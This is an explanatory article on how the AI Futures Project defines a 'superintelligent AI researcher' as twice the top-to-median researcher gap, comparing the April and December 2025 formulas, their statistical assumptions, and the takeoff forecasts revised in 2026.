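# Defining the superintelligent AI researcher by multiples of the gap between top and median human researchers

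## Why forecasts need milestones above the best human researcher

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is a hypothetical AI system that is far better at AI research than any human. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It is one of the group's milestones, which range from AI that automates computer programming to AI that exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The group defines a SIAR as surpassing the best human researcher at a leading AI company by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.

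### Takeoff forecasts

AI forecasters usually separate timelines, which concern when AI will reach some important level of ability, from takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI goes from there to abilities far beyond those of people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the time between an AI that can do all the coding in AI research and an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain gets from the first to the second during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought that year the most likely, but their median dates, which they considered as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later.

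The reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop, which Lifland described in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). More capable AIs do research faster, and faster research produces more capable AIs. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on the software part of the loop because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train its next AI, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

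The loop can also weaken. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and progress keeps accelerating only if the AIs' research skill grows fast enough to compensate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the April 2025 forecast in December of that year, treats this as an open question. When the group considered only improvements in the AIs' research judgement, each doubling of the speedup from AI was faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. More computing power and better coding also speed up progress, so the median takeoff does not stop, but in some simulations the takeoff fizzles out and superintelligence has to wait for more hardware.

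A takeoff forecast therefore has to continue past the point where AI matches the best human researcher. Forecasters can define earlier milestones by comparing the AI with people, such as the median or top researcher at a leading company, but beyond that point there is no human to compare it with.

For each pair of neighbouring milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one to the other with no AI help and a fixed supply of hardware. They then estimate how much the AIs at each milestone would speed up the work, and a simulation turns the two estimates into calendar time. Nobody can estimate how long people would need to get from the best human researcher to something much better until "much better" is defined. Superintelligence could serve as the next milestone, but it differs from a top human researcher in two ways at once, since it is both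 further above people and superior in every field. A milestone for research alone tracks the skill that speeds up further AI progress.

### The milestones

The April 2025 forecast has four:

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.
- A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including deciding what to investigate, again faster and in many copies.
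- A **superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR)** is vastly better at AI research than the best human researchers.
- An **artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The first two milestones require both high speed and many copies. A superhuman coder has to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, and the company has to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.

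The December 2025 model dropped those requirements and changed the list at both ends. An automated coder (AC) replaced the superhuman coder as the main coding milestone. It only has to be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) later described this as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The SAR likewise became an AI that matches the best human researcher and can replace all of the company's researchers. It no longer had to be 30 times faster.

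The other change was a new milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A SIAR, by contrast, is far above people, but in only one field. The AI Futures Project warns that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its timing for TED-AI and ASI is less well supported than its timing for the research milestones. The group largely stopped using the older term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in such forecasts because people define it differently.

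### Research taste, the progress multiplier and effective compute

The model divides the skills of an AI researcher into coding and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. Suppose two researchers code equally fast, and each has enough computing power for ten experiments a month. If the first picks one experiment that leads to a better AI and the second picks three, the second gets three times as many improvements from the same computing power.

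Research taste matters more once AIs do the coding. The company is then limited by computing power for experiments rather than by coding, so its progress depends on how much it learns from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an extreme case in which implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. Speeding up the rest of their work could at most double the pace of research. AI can exceed that limit if it also picks much better experiments, because the same slow implementation work then goes into more valuable projects.

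The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. If a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would have made in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would give a multiplier of 5. This is much smaller than the speedup in coding itself, which they put at about 100, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. The comparison leaves out growth in computing power by assuming that neither the company with AI help nor the imagined company without it expands its hardware by much.

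Effective compute combines hardware and software in one measure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI, and adjusts it for progress in algorithms. If a company finds a method that gives the same performance for half the calculation, and also trains its next AI with three times as much calculation as before, its effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly describes overall AI capability as the product of training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover.

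### Ratios, logarithms and distributions

The definition of a SIAR is a piece of measurement, and it uses a few ideas from statistics.

A raise from $100,000 to $200,000 and a raise from $1,000,000 to $1,100,000 have the same difference, $100,000, but different ratios, 2 and 1.1. AI forecasters mostly work with ratios because the quantities they track tend to multiply over time.

**Doublings and log scales.** On a logarithmic (log) scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced because each is double the one before. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, and so does going from 8 to 64, though the differences are 7 and 56. The number of doublings from *a* to *b* is log₂(*b*/*a*). The halfway point between two numbers also depends on the scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a progress multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a SAR,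 and they interpolate between these values on a log scale. The halfway multiplier is therefore about 11 (√(5 × 25)), whereas it would be 15 on an ordinary scale.

A researcher at the 90th percentile of a group is better than 90% of it. Percentiles show only rank, so the best runner in a club has the same percentile whether they are ahead of the next runner by a second or by a minute.

The **standard deviation** (SD) measures how widely a group spreads around its average. If the men in a town average 175 cm in height with an SD of 7 cm, a man of 182 cm is one SD above average and a man of 189 cm is two. When heights follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, one SD above average is about the 84th percentile, two about the 98th and three about the 99.9th. The December 2025 model does the reverse, converting a percentile to a number of SDs to place an AI relative to human researchers.

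A quantity has a **lognormal distribution** if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Income is roughly lognormal, with most people bunched fairly low and a long tail of high earners. Suppose the value of researchers' work is lognormal, the median researcher's work is worth 1 unit, and each SD above the median doubles that value. Researchers one, two and three SDs above the median then produce 2, 4 and 8 units. Under an ordinary bell curve, each SD would instead add a fixed amount.

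Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers inside a leading AI company is lognormally distributed, so the gap between two researchers can be stated either as a multiple of value or as a number of standard deviations. They present the assumption as a simplification and doubt that it holds among the company's weakest researchers, because hiring filters out weaker candidates.

### The forecasts in late 2026

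The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

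A much larger revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the central measurement, Anthropic's own version of a general index of AI capability, was growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

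Doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Cotra derives this from the definition of effective compute. Software is only one of its two factors, so software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace on its own. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter about equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the software speedup at 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour, and then raises the labour estimate to about 10 times because ideas have become harder to find in the meantime. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speedup at about 12 times.

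There are good reasons for caution about METR's figure. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike most research. And outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

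Even so, the finding changed the forecasters' views substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. All the forecasters now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a SAR even odds of arriving before 2029.

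Their methods gave different dates for a SAR. Extending the recent trend in AIs' research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, gave a median of February 2027, and a later date once the simulations also had to match a slower pace in May 2026. They called METR's findings the biggest influence on their new dates, so an acceleration near the bottom of METR's range would reverse much of the revision.

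Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He added that if nobody slowed development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The effect of a deliberate slowdown on these dates depends on its form. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that such a rule would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement.

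## How the definition is worded and calculated

The AI Futures Project has published two versions of the SIAR definition, in April and December 2025. Both use twice the gap in skill between a leading company's top and median researchers. The April version measures that gap by comparing the value of researchers' work, while the December version converts percentiles into standard deviations. The two versions agree if skill follows a lognormal distribution, but otherwise they can differ by a factor of hundreds.

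### The April 2025 wording

Kokotajlo and Lifland first give a short definition, in which the gap between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice the gap between an automated median researcher and a SAR. The automated median researcher is an AI with the skill of the company's median human researcher. Under the April 2025 definitions, a SAR and a SIAR both had to be much faster and more numerous than people, so comparing AIs with other AIs excludes speed and numbers from the gap.

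The definition compares researchers by their skill at the thinking involved in research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland equate with the value of a researcher's labour. It excludes limits set by computing power. Suppose one researcher's thinking is worth four times another's, but both have the same number of chips and spend much of the week waiting for experiments to finish. The better researcher might get only twice as much done, but under the definition they still differ by a factor of four.

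Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the distance from the top researcher to a SIAR as "2 doublings more" than the distance from the median researcher to the top one. In brackets, they restate this as a difference that is "2x greater in log space". The two descriptions usually give different results, although they sound equivalent.

Let *R* be the top-to-median ratio, so that the top researcher's work is worth *R* times the median researcher's. The top researcher is then log₂ *R* doublings above the median.

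- **Twice the gap in log space.** The SIAR is 2 × log₂ *R* doublings above the top researcher. Its work is worth *R* × *R* = *R*² times the top researcher's.
- **Two doublings more.** The SIAR is log₂ *R* + 2 doublings above the top researcher. Its work is worth *R* × 4 = 4*R* times the top researcher's.

The two readings give the same result only when *R* is 4. The top researcher is then two doublings above the median, so adding two more doublings has the same effect as doubling the gap. The second reading is more demanding when *R* is below 4, and the first is more demanding when *R* is above 4.

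Kokotajlo and Lifland use two values of *R* from a small survey of researchers, 3.25 for research taste alone and 6.25 for research ability as a whole. The table gives the value of a SIAR's work as a multiple of the top researcher's. Its last row is for a gap measured on an ordinary scale instead of a log scale.

| Reading | Formula | *R* = 3.25 | *R* = 4 | *R* = 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the gap in log space | *R*² | 10.6 | 16 | 39 |
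| Two doublings more | 4*R* | 13 | 16 | 25 |
| Twice the gap on an ordinary scale | (3*R* − 2)/*R* | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

In the last row, if the median researcher does 1 unit of work, the top researcher does 3.25, a difference of 2.25 units. Adding twice that difference to 3.25 gives 7.75, which is about 2.4 times the top researcher's work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this ordinary-scale reading in a footnote because the log scale better fits the distribution of researchers' abilities. An ordinary scale would also make the SIAR a strange kind of superintelligence, only 2.4 times as good as the top researcher, who is 3.25 times as good as the median one. However large *R* became, the SIAR would always be less than three times as good as the top researcher.

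### Which reading the forecast uses

Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations use twice the gap in log space. To estimate how much a SIAR would speed up research, they treat the step from SAR to SIAR as two top-to-median jumps and calculate 3.25², which they round to 10. They then multiply the SAR's progress multiplier of 25 by 10 to get 250. Doubling 3.25 twice instead of squaring it would have given 13, and a result of 25 × 13 = 325.

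Their estimate of how long the step would take uses the same reading. They assume that each time total research effort doubles, the value of the AIs' labour doubles a fixed number of times. In their main example, people have put in about 10 years of research, measured at the 2025 pace, by the time an automated median researcher exists. Without AI help, people would need another 5 years to get from there to a SAR. Total effort would then have grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

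Crossing a gap twice as large in log space requires multiplying total effort by the same factor twice more. Total effort has to reach 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34 years, so the second gap takes about 19 years beyond the 15 already spent. If the first gap takes 10 years instead of 5, total effort doubles from 10 to 20 years, and the second gap takes 20 × 2 × 2 − 20 = 60 years.

This method doesn't require a value for *R* because it uses only the relative sizes of the two gaps. The other reading would require one, and would change the 19-year figure to about 21 years if *R* is 3.25 or 16 years if *R* is 6.25. Both changes are tiny compared with the forecasters' 80% interval, which runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

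Another, more general reason to prefer twice the log gap is that the definition concerns only labour, while the figures of 3.25 and 6.25 also reflect computing power. They come from asking how much faster a company's research would go with better researchers, and that pace depends on both. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that measuring labour directly would give roughly the same result.

Suppose the pace of research grows with the square root of the value of labour, so that labour worth four times as much only doubles the pace. A top-to-median ratio of 6.25 in labour then becomes a ratio of 2.5 in pace. With twice the log gap, a forecaster gets the same result starting from either ratio. Starting from labour, a SIAR's labour is worth 6.25² ≈ 39 times the top researcher's, which gives √39 ≈ 6.25 times the pace. Starting from pace also gives 2.5² = 6.25. With two extra doublings, the results differ.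 Starting from labour gives 4 × 6.25 = 25 times the value and therefore √25 = 5 times the pace, while starting from pace gives 4 × 2.5 = 10 times the pace.

Read strictly, "2x greater" could also mean three times as large as the gap. A SIAR would then be *R*³ times as good as the top researcher, or about 34 times at a ratio of 3.25. The April arithmetic and the December formula both rule out this reading.

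A larger uncertainty in the April text is which skills count. The definition covers all the cognitive tasks of research, including engineering, so 6.25 fits its wording better than 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless use 3.25 in their calculation, reasoning that engineering may no longer limit progress much once AIs have surpassed the best human researchers. Lifland also summarised the milestone in terms of research taste on AXRP. Using 6.25 would raise the calculated progress multiplier from 250 to almost 1,000.

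### Speed and copies

Like the superhuman coder and the SAR, the April SIAR also has to work at 30 times the best human's speed, with 30 times as many AI agents as the company has human researchers.

The speed condition refers to how long a task takes from start to finish, excluding time spent waiting for experiments. An AI that writes 30 times as fast as a person would fail if it made more false starts, while a slower one might pass if it got things right the first time. Each agent can consist of several copies of the AI that attempt the same task and submit the best result.

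The definition requires thirty times as many copies as the company has researchers, so it would be easier to meet if AI led the company to hire fewer people or dismiss some. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore use the number of researchers the company would have had without research automation, according to their projections from 2025.

The AI must also be able to stand in for top researchers in different specialities. Thousands of copies of a researcher who excels in only one area wouldn't meet the condition.

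Kokotajlo and Lifland applied these conditions to OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*. They project that by 2027 it would have computing power equal to about 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. With 5% of that, it could run about 200,000 copies of an AI researcher. They treat these as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best human. That is about 30 times their projection for OpenBrain's research staff, which implies a staff of roughly 1,700.

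The speedup in the definition of a superhuman coder applies to the human side of the comparison, as Lifland explained to Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP. Suppose the company could copy each of its human coders 30 times and make every copy work 30 times as fast, without AI help. An AI counts as a superhuman coder if the company would be equally happy with the AI or with this enlarged human workforce. Filan had at first understood the term to mean an AI that matches the company's ordinary staff when it runs 30 times as fast and in 30 times the numbers. That milestone would be easier to reach, because speed and numbers could make up for weaker skill.

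For a SIAR, the imaginary workforce would consist of researchers far better than any real one, again copied and sped up 30 times. It differs from the SAR workforce only in the quality of its research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of a SAR's effect to come from its speed and number of copies. In one of their estimates, making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up software progress only about 7 times, because each researcher then has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by another 3, and raising them all to the level of the best multiplies it by 2.5. They then reduce the total to 26 because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. Without the extra speed and copies, only the 2.5 and the reduction for blind spots would remain. A forecaster therefore can't simply apply the multipliers for the April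 definitions, 25 for a SAR and 250 for a SIAR, to the December definitions.

### The December 2025 formula

The December version applies the idea of a gap to research taste, which it treats separately from coding. The AI Futures Project measures the gap in three steps:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the company's actual researchers, for example by sampling from parallel Earths.
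2. Find the AI's percentile in this imaginary population.
3. Convert the percentile to a number of standard deviations above the median, *s*, as if the population followed a normal distribution. Statisticians call this conversion the inverse normal function.

An AI is a SIAR when

*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top) = 2 × (*s*(top) − *s*(median)).

The median researcher is at the 50th percentile, so *s*(median) is zero and the equation simplifies to *s*(SIAR) = 3 × *s*(top). A SIAR is therefore three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher.

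The imaginary population is necessary because percentiles within a real company can't distinguish between AIs that are better than all of its researchers. If the company has 1,000 researchers, an AI slightly better than the best of them and an AI a hundred times better would both be at the 100th percentile. An unlimited population includes people better than the company's best researcher, so the two AIs can have different percentiles.

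The December method expresses rarity in standard deviations, which differs from the usual calculation. Suppose the men in a town average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm. By the usual calculation, a man of 210 cm is five standard deviations above average. But if one man in 10,000 is at least that tall, perhaps because a few have a growth disorder, the December method gives about 3.7, because it uses only his rarity. The two methods agree only when the thing measured follows a bell curve.

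### A worked example

The model puts the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000. On a normal distribution, that is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR is three times as far above the median, at 3 × 3.09 = 9.27 standard deviations. About one draw in 10²⁰ from that distribution would be that good.

To estimate how much better a SIAR's research would be, the model uses a lognormal distribution of taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The group's central estimate in December 2025 was that the top researcher's taste was 3.7 times the median researcher's. A SIAR is three such gaps above the median researcher and two above the top researcher, so its taste is about 50 times the median researcher's (3.7³) and about 14 times the top researcher's (3.7²).

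On AXRP, Lifland described taste as a multiplier on the value a company gets from its experiments. If an advance would take the median researcher 1,000 chip-days of experiments, the top researcher could make it with about 270 and a SIAR with about 20.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported new estimates of the ratio. Lifland raised his from 3.7 to 4, Kokotajlo's was also 4, and Halstead's was 4.35. A ratio of 4 makes a SIAR 64 times as good as the median researcher and 16 times as good as the top one. At Halstead's ratio, those multiples are about 82 and 19. A SIAR's advantage over the median is the ratio cubed, so an 8% increase in the ratio raises that advantage by 26%. By coincidence, 4 is also the ratio at which the two April descriptions agree.

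The rarity of a SIAR depends heavily on where the top researcher stands, as the table shows, but its taste relative to the top researcher stays the same as long as the top-to-median ratio is 3.7.

| Top researcher is the best of about | *s*(top) | *s*(SIAR) | Rarity of a SIAR | SIAR's taste relative to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 6.98 | 1 in 7 × 10¹¹ | 14 times |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 9.27 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 14 times |
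| 10,000 | 3.72 | 11.16 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ | 14 times |

How good the best of 1,000 researchers is also depends on luck. In about 80% of companies that size, the best researcher would be between 2.8 and 3.7 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR defined by that person's actual position could then be 8.5 to 11.1 standard deviations above the median. The model avoids this variation by fixing the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile.

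These rarities are much more extreme than one comparison in the April forecast suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated there that with a thousand or a million Earths, there might be a human with about ten times the research taste of the best people today, which they said corresponded loosely to a SIAR. On the December scale, if each of a million Earths had a company with 1,000 researchers, the best of these billion researchers would be about 6 standard deviations above the median. With a ratio of 3.7, that person would be only about 3.4 times as good as the top researcher at a single company. Finding one human at the level of a SIAR would take about 10¹⁷ Earths.

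### When the two versions agree

If the value of researchers' work is lognormally distributed, its logarithm rises by the same amount with each standard deviation. Doubling a gap in standard deviations therefore doubles it in log space too, so both versions of the definition put a SIAR at *R*² times the top researcher's level, whatever *R* is and wherever the top researcher falls in the distribution.

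With other distributions, they give different results. Suppose the top researcher is again at the 99.9th percentile and 3.7 times as good as the median, but the value of researchers' work follows an ordinary bell curve above the median. Each standard deviation then adds a fixed amount of value instead of multiplying it. The December formula makes a SIAR only about 2.5 times as good as the top researcher, which is the ordinary-scale result that Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected in April.

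If research ability follows a power law, exceptional researchers are more common than a lognormal distribution allows, and the share of people above a given level falls by the same factor each time the level doubles. That factor must be about 27 to fit the same median and top researcher. A one-in-10²⁰ researcher would then be nearly 4,000 times as good as the top researcher. The April version, read as twice the log gap, gives 14 in all three cases.

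All three distributions fit the same two facts, the top researcher's percentile and the top-to-median ratio. They differ in how skill rises between the median and the top, and they differ much more in how it rises beyond the top. Measurements of researchers within a company can help estimate the rise between the median and the top, but they provide little evidence about people as rare as one in 10²⁰.

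The December version has the advantage of needing only a ranking. An AI's percentile among researchers depends on which of them it is better than, but not by how much. This matters because research taste has no natural unit. One evaluator might score it by the computing power a researcher saves, another by how often the researcher correctly predicts an experiment's result. As long as both put everyone in the same order, they get the same percentiles and the same *s*. The April version requires them to agree on a unit as well. Twice the log gap still picks out the same AI if one evaluator's scores are a fixed power of the other's, such as the square root, but other changes of unit can change the result.

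This advantage is greatest while the AI is still within the range of real people, because nobody can rank an AI against researchers from parallel Earths. The group also needs more than a ranking to forecast how fast research would go. It first has to convert *s* into taste, which again requires the top-to-median ratio and the lognormal assumption.

The December version also has a problem if human ability has a ceiling, a level that nobody would exceed however many people one sampled. An AI just above the ceiling would be better than 100% of the imaginary population, and the inverse normal function has no finite value at 100%. If the ceiling were 7 standard deviations above the median, an AI's score would jump from 7 to infinity as it passed the ceiling, so it would meet the SIAR threshold of 9.27 and a threshold of 20 or 100 at the same moment. The definition could then no longer distinguish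 a slightly superhuman researcher from a vastly superhuman one. The April version avoids this problem because 14 times the top researcher's value remains a definite target even if no human could reach it.

The model's simulations avoid this problem because they calculate *s* from an AI's effective compute rather than its percentile. An AI's *s* rises linearly with the logarithm of its effective compute, both within the human range and above it.

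### Changes to the other conditions

The December version also changed the requirements that have nothing to do with the size of the gap.

| | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that must exceed the top human's by twice the gap | All the cognitive tasks of AI research | Research taste |
| Coding | Part of the general skill requirement | Must be able to replace all the company's human coders |
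| Speed | 30 times as fast as the best human | No separate requirement |
| Copies | 30 times as many agents as human researchers | No separate requirement |
| Share of the company's computing power | 5% | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |

The AI Futures Project defines the December SAR by imagining a present-day company whose human researchers are all as good as its best one. The SAR must match that group's research taste while using 1% of the company's computing power. A SIAR has the same budget but must have far better taste. The budget for coding is larger because people at AI companies currently spend more time coding than choosing experiments. Using the present day as the baseline keeps the milestone fixed even if companies later lay off staff.

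The budgets exclude AIs that achieve good results only by using enormous amounts of computing power. If an AI could choose experiments brilliantly but needed half the company's chips to do so, much less computing power would be left to run the experiments. It wouldn't count as a SIAR until it needed few enough chips to fit within the budgets.

Dropping the speed and copy requirements makes the milestone easier to reach. An AI with the research taste of a SIAR could now qualify even if it took as long as a person to make each decision. Lifland told AXRP that the automated coder, which went through the same change, was a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder but still fairly demanding.

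In the April definition, a SIAR's advantage over the best human researcher included its engineering. The December definition makes coding a minimum requirement instead. A SIAR must be able to take over the company's coding, but it doesn't have to exceed the best human coder by twice the top-to-median gap.

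## Why the gap between median and top researchers was chosen, and whose gap it is

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why they measure the gap between median and top researchers on a log scale, but not why they chose that gap. The way they use it suggests two advantages. People at AI companies can estimate it, and forecasters can convert it into years of research and faster progress. Its main weakness is that it depends on who works at the company. A bigger staff, stricter hiring or a wider comparison group would each move the SIAR milestone without any change in the AI.

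### The stated reasons

They chose the log scale because it fits researchers' abilities better, which is plausible if research consists of many steps whose effects multiply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a weak programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. Small advantages also compound. A researcher who is 20% better at each of seven stages of a project, from choosing the question to interpreting the result, would be about 3.6 times as productive overall (1.2⁷).

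A survey of 12 people offers a little direct evidence on the lognormal assumption. A member of the modelling team described it in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). If the assumption holds, each standard deviation should multiply research taste by the same factor between the 90th percentile and the top of the company as between the median and the top. The team compared the two, and the median ratio was 1.01 if respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Both are close to the expected value of 1, though the team member advised taking the result with a huge grain of salt.

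Pay is also heavily skewed, ranging from around $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to over $30 million for the most sought-after people. But Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* describes the view that the highest earners are simply far better at research as the "naive explanation".

The AI Futures Project says it focused on research taste in the December version because it expects better taste to be the main driver of any software-only takeoff. Its other reason is that it considers taste a more natural unit than the number of parallel workers, which some other forecasters use.

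### What the gap is useful for

Nobody has met a superintelligent researcher, but people at AI companies know both typical and outstanding ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland could therefore ask acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one.

Asking about whole companies also avoids dividing the credit for a joint result. The best researchers often decide what other people work on, so their influence is larger than their own output. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised this as an objection to the December model, which calculates a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. The team replied that it had intended to replace the average but had run out of time.

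The gap is also easy to convert into research effort, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do in estimating 19 years between a SAR and a SIAR. If the value of the AIs' labour doubles *r* times with each doubling of total effort, crossing a gap with a ratio of *R* requires multiplying total effort by *R*^(1/*r*). Kokotajlo and Lifland use a factor of 1.5 per gap, which corresponds to an *R* of about 5 and an *r* of about 4.

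The accuracy of the conversion depends on the estimate of *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Tom Davidson, who built an earlier takeoff model, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. If *r* is 1.2, each gap would multiply total effort by 3.8, and people working without AI help would need about 520 years, instead of 19, to get from a SAR to a SIAR.

The human range is also useful as a common scale for very different skills. Chess ratings and exam scores have no unit in common, but a forecaster can see how long AIs took to get from the median person to the best one on both. To estimate how quickly AIs' research taste will improve, the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures.

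Finally, the December model needs the top-to-median ratio anyway to work out whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate, so using the same gap to define a SIAR doesn't require any new measurement.

### Larger companies have better top researchers

A company's top researcher is the best of a sample, and the best of a large sample is usually better than the best of a small one. Using a top-to-median ratio of 3.7 for companies of every size ignores this, because it implies that the best of 10,000 researchers is no better than the best of 100. The alternative is to fix the value of a standard deviation and let the ratio change with company size.

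The calculation has three steps:

1. In the December model, 3.09 standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7. One standard deviation therefore multiplies it by 3.7^(1/3.09) ≈ 1.53.
2. On a normal distribution, the best of 100 people is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the median. The best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above it. A SIAR is three times as far above the median.
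3. Raising 1.53 to the number of standard deviations gives taste relative to the median researcher.

| Researchers at the company | *s*(top) | *s*(SIAR) | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | SIAR's taste relative to the median | SIAR's taste relative to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 2.9 times | 24 times | 8 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 3.9 times | 61 times | 16 times |
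| 10,000 | 3.85 | 11.6 | 5.1 times | 133 times | 26 times |

An AI with 100 times the median researcher's taste would be a SIAR at the company of 1,000 but not at the company of 10,000, even if the two companies' median researchers were equally good. The model's figure of 50 times the median is lower than the 61 in the table because the 99.9th percentile is slightly below the average position of the best of 1,000 people.

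Kokotajlo and Lifland had a similar problem with the progress multiplier, which would rise sharply if a company dismissed its staff. As with the number of copies, they use projected staff instead, and they use OpenBrain's projection for every company. They call this the least bad solution they have found and invite others to suggest a better one.

The December model fixes the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, so the milestone doesn't move as a company grows. But it is still unclear which group people have in mind when they estimate the ratio between top and median researchers. Someone who puts the best researcher at 3.7 times the median may be thinking of 100 close colleagues or of a whole company of several thousand.

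This affects more than the definition. In the model's median case, research taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, but it would have to double 0.315 times to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Because of this shortfall, each doubling of the speedup takes about 20% longer than the last when only taste improves (2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2).

Suppose the ratio of 3.7 actually describes the best of 100 researchers, at the 99th percentile. The same ratio is then spread over only 2.33 standard deviations, so each one multiplies taste by 1.75 instead of 1.53. If AIs still gain the same number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute, the 0.248 becomes 0.329. Each doubling of the speedup would then take about 3% less time than the one before, and progress would accelerate. If 3.7 describes the best of 10,000, each doubling would take about 44%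 longer than the last. Whether taste alone produces an accelerating takeoff in the median case can therefore depend on the size of the group people have in mind.

### Hiring cutoffs

AI companies try to hire only people above some standard, which removes much of the lower half of the distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that salaries at these companies imply a much smaller gap between the weakest and the median researcher than between the median and the best. They thought this partly reflected a real difference in ability caused by the cutoff, but didn't have time to include it in the forecast.

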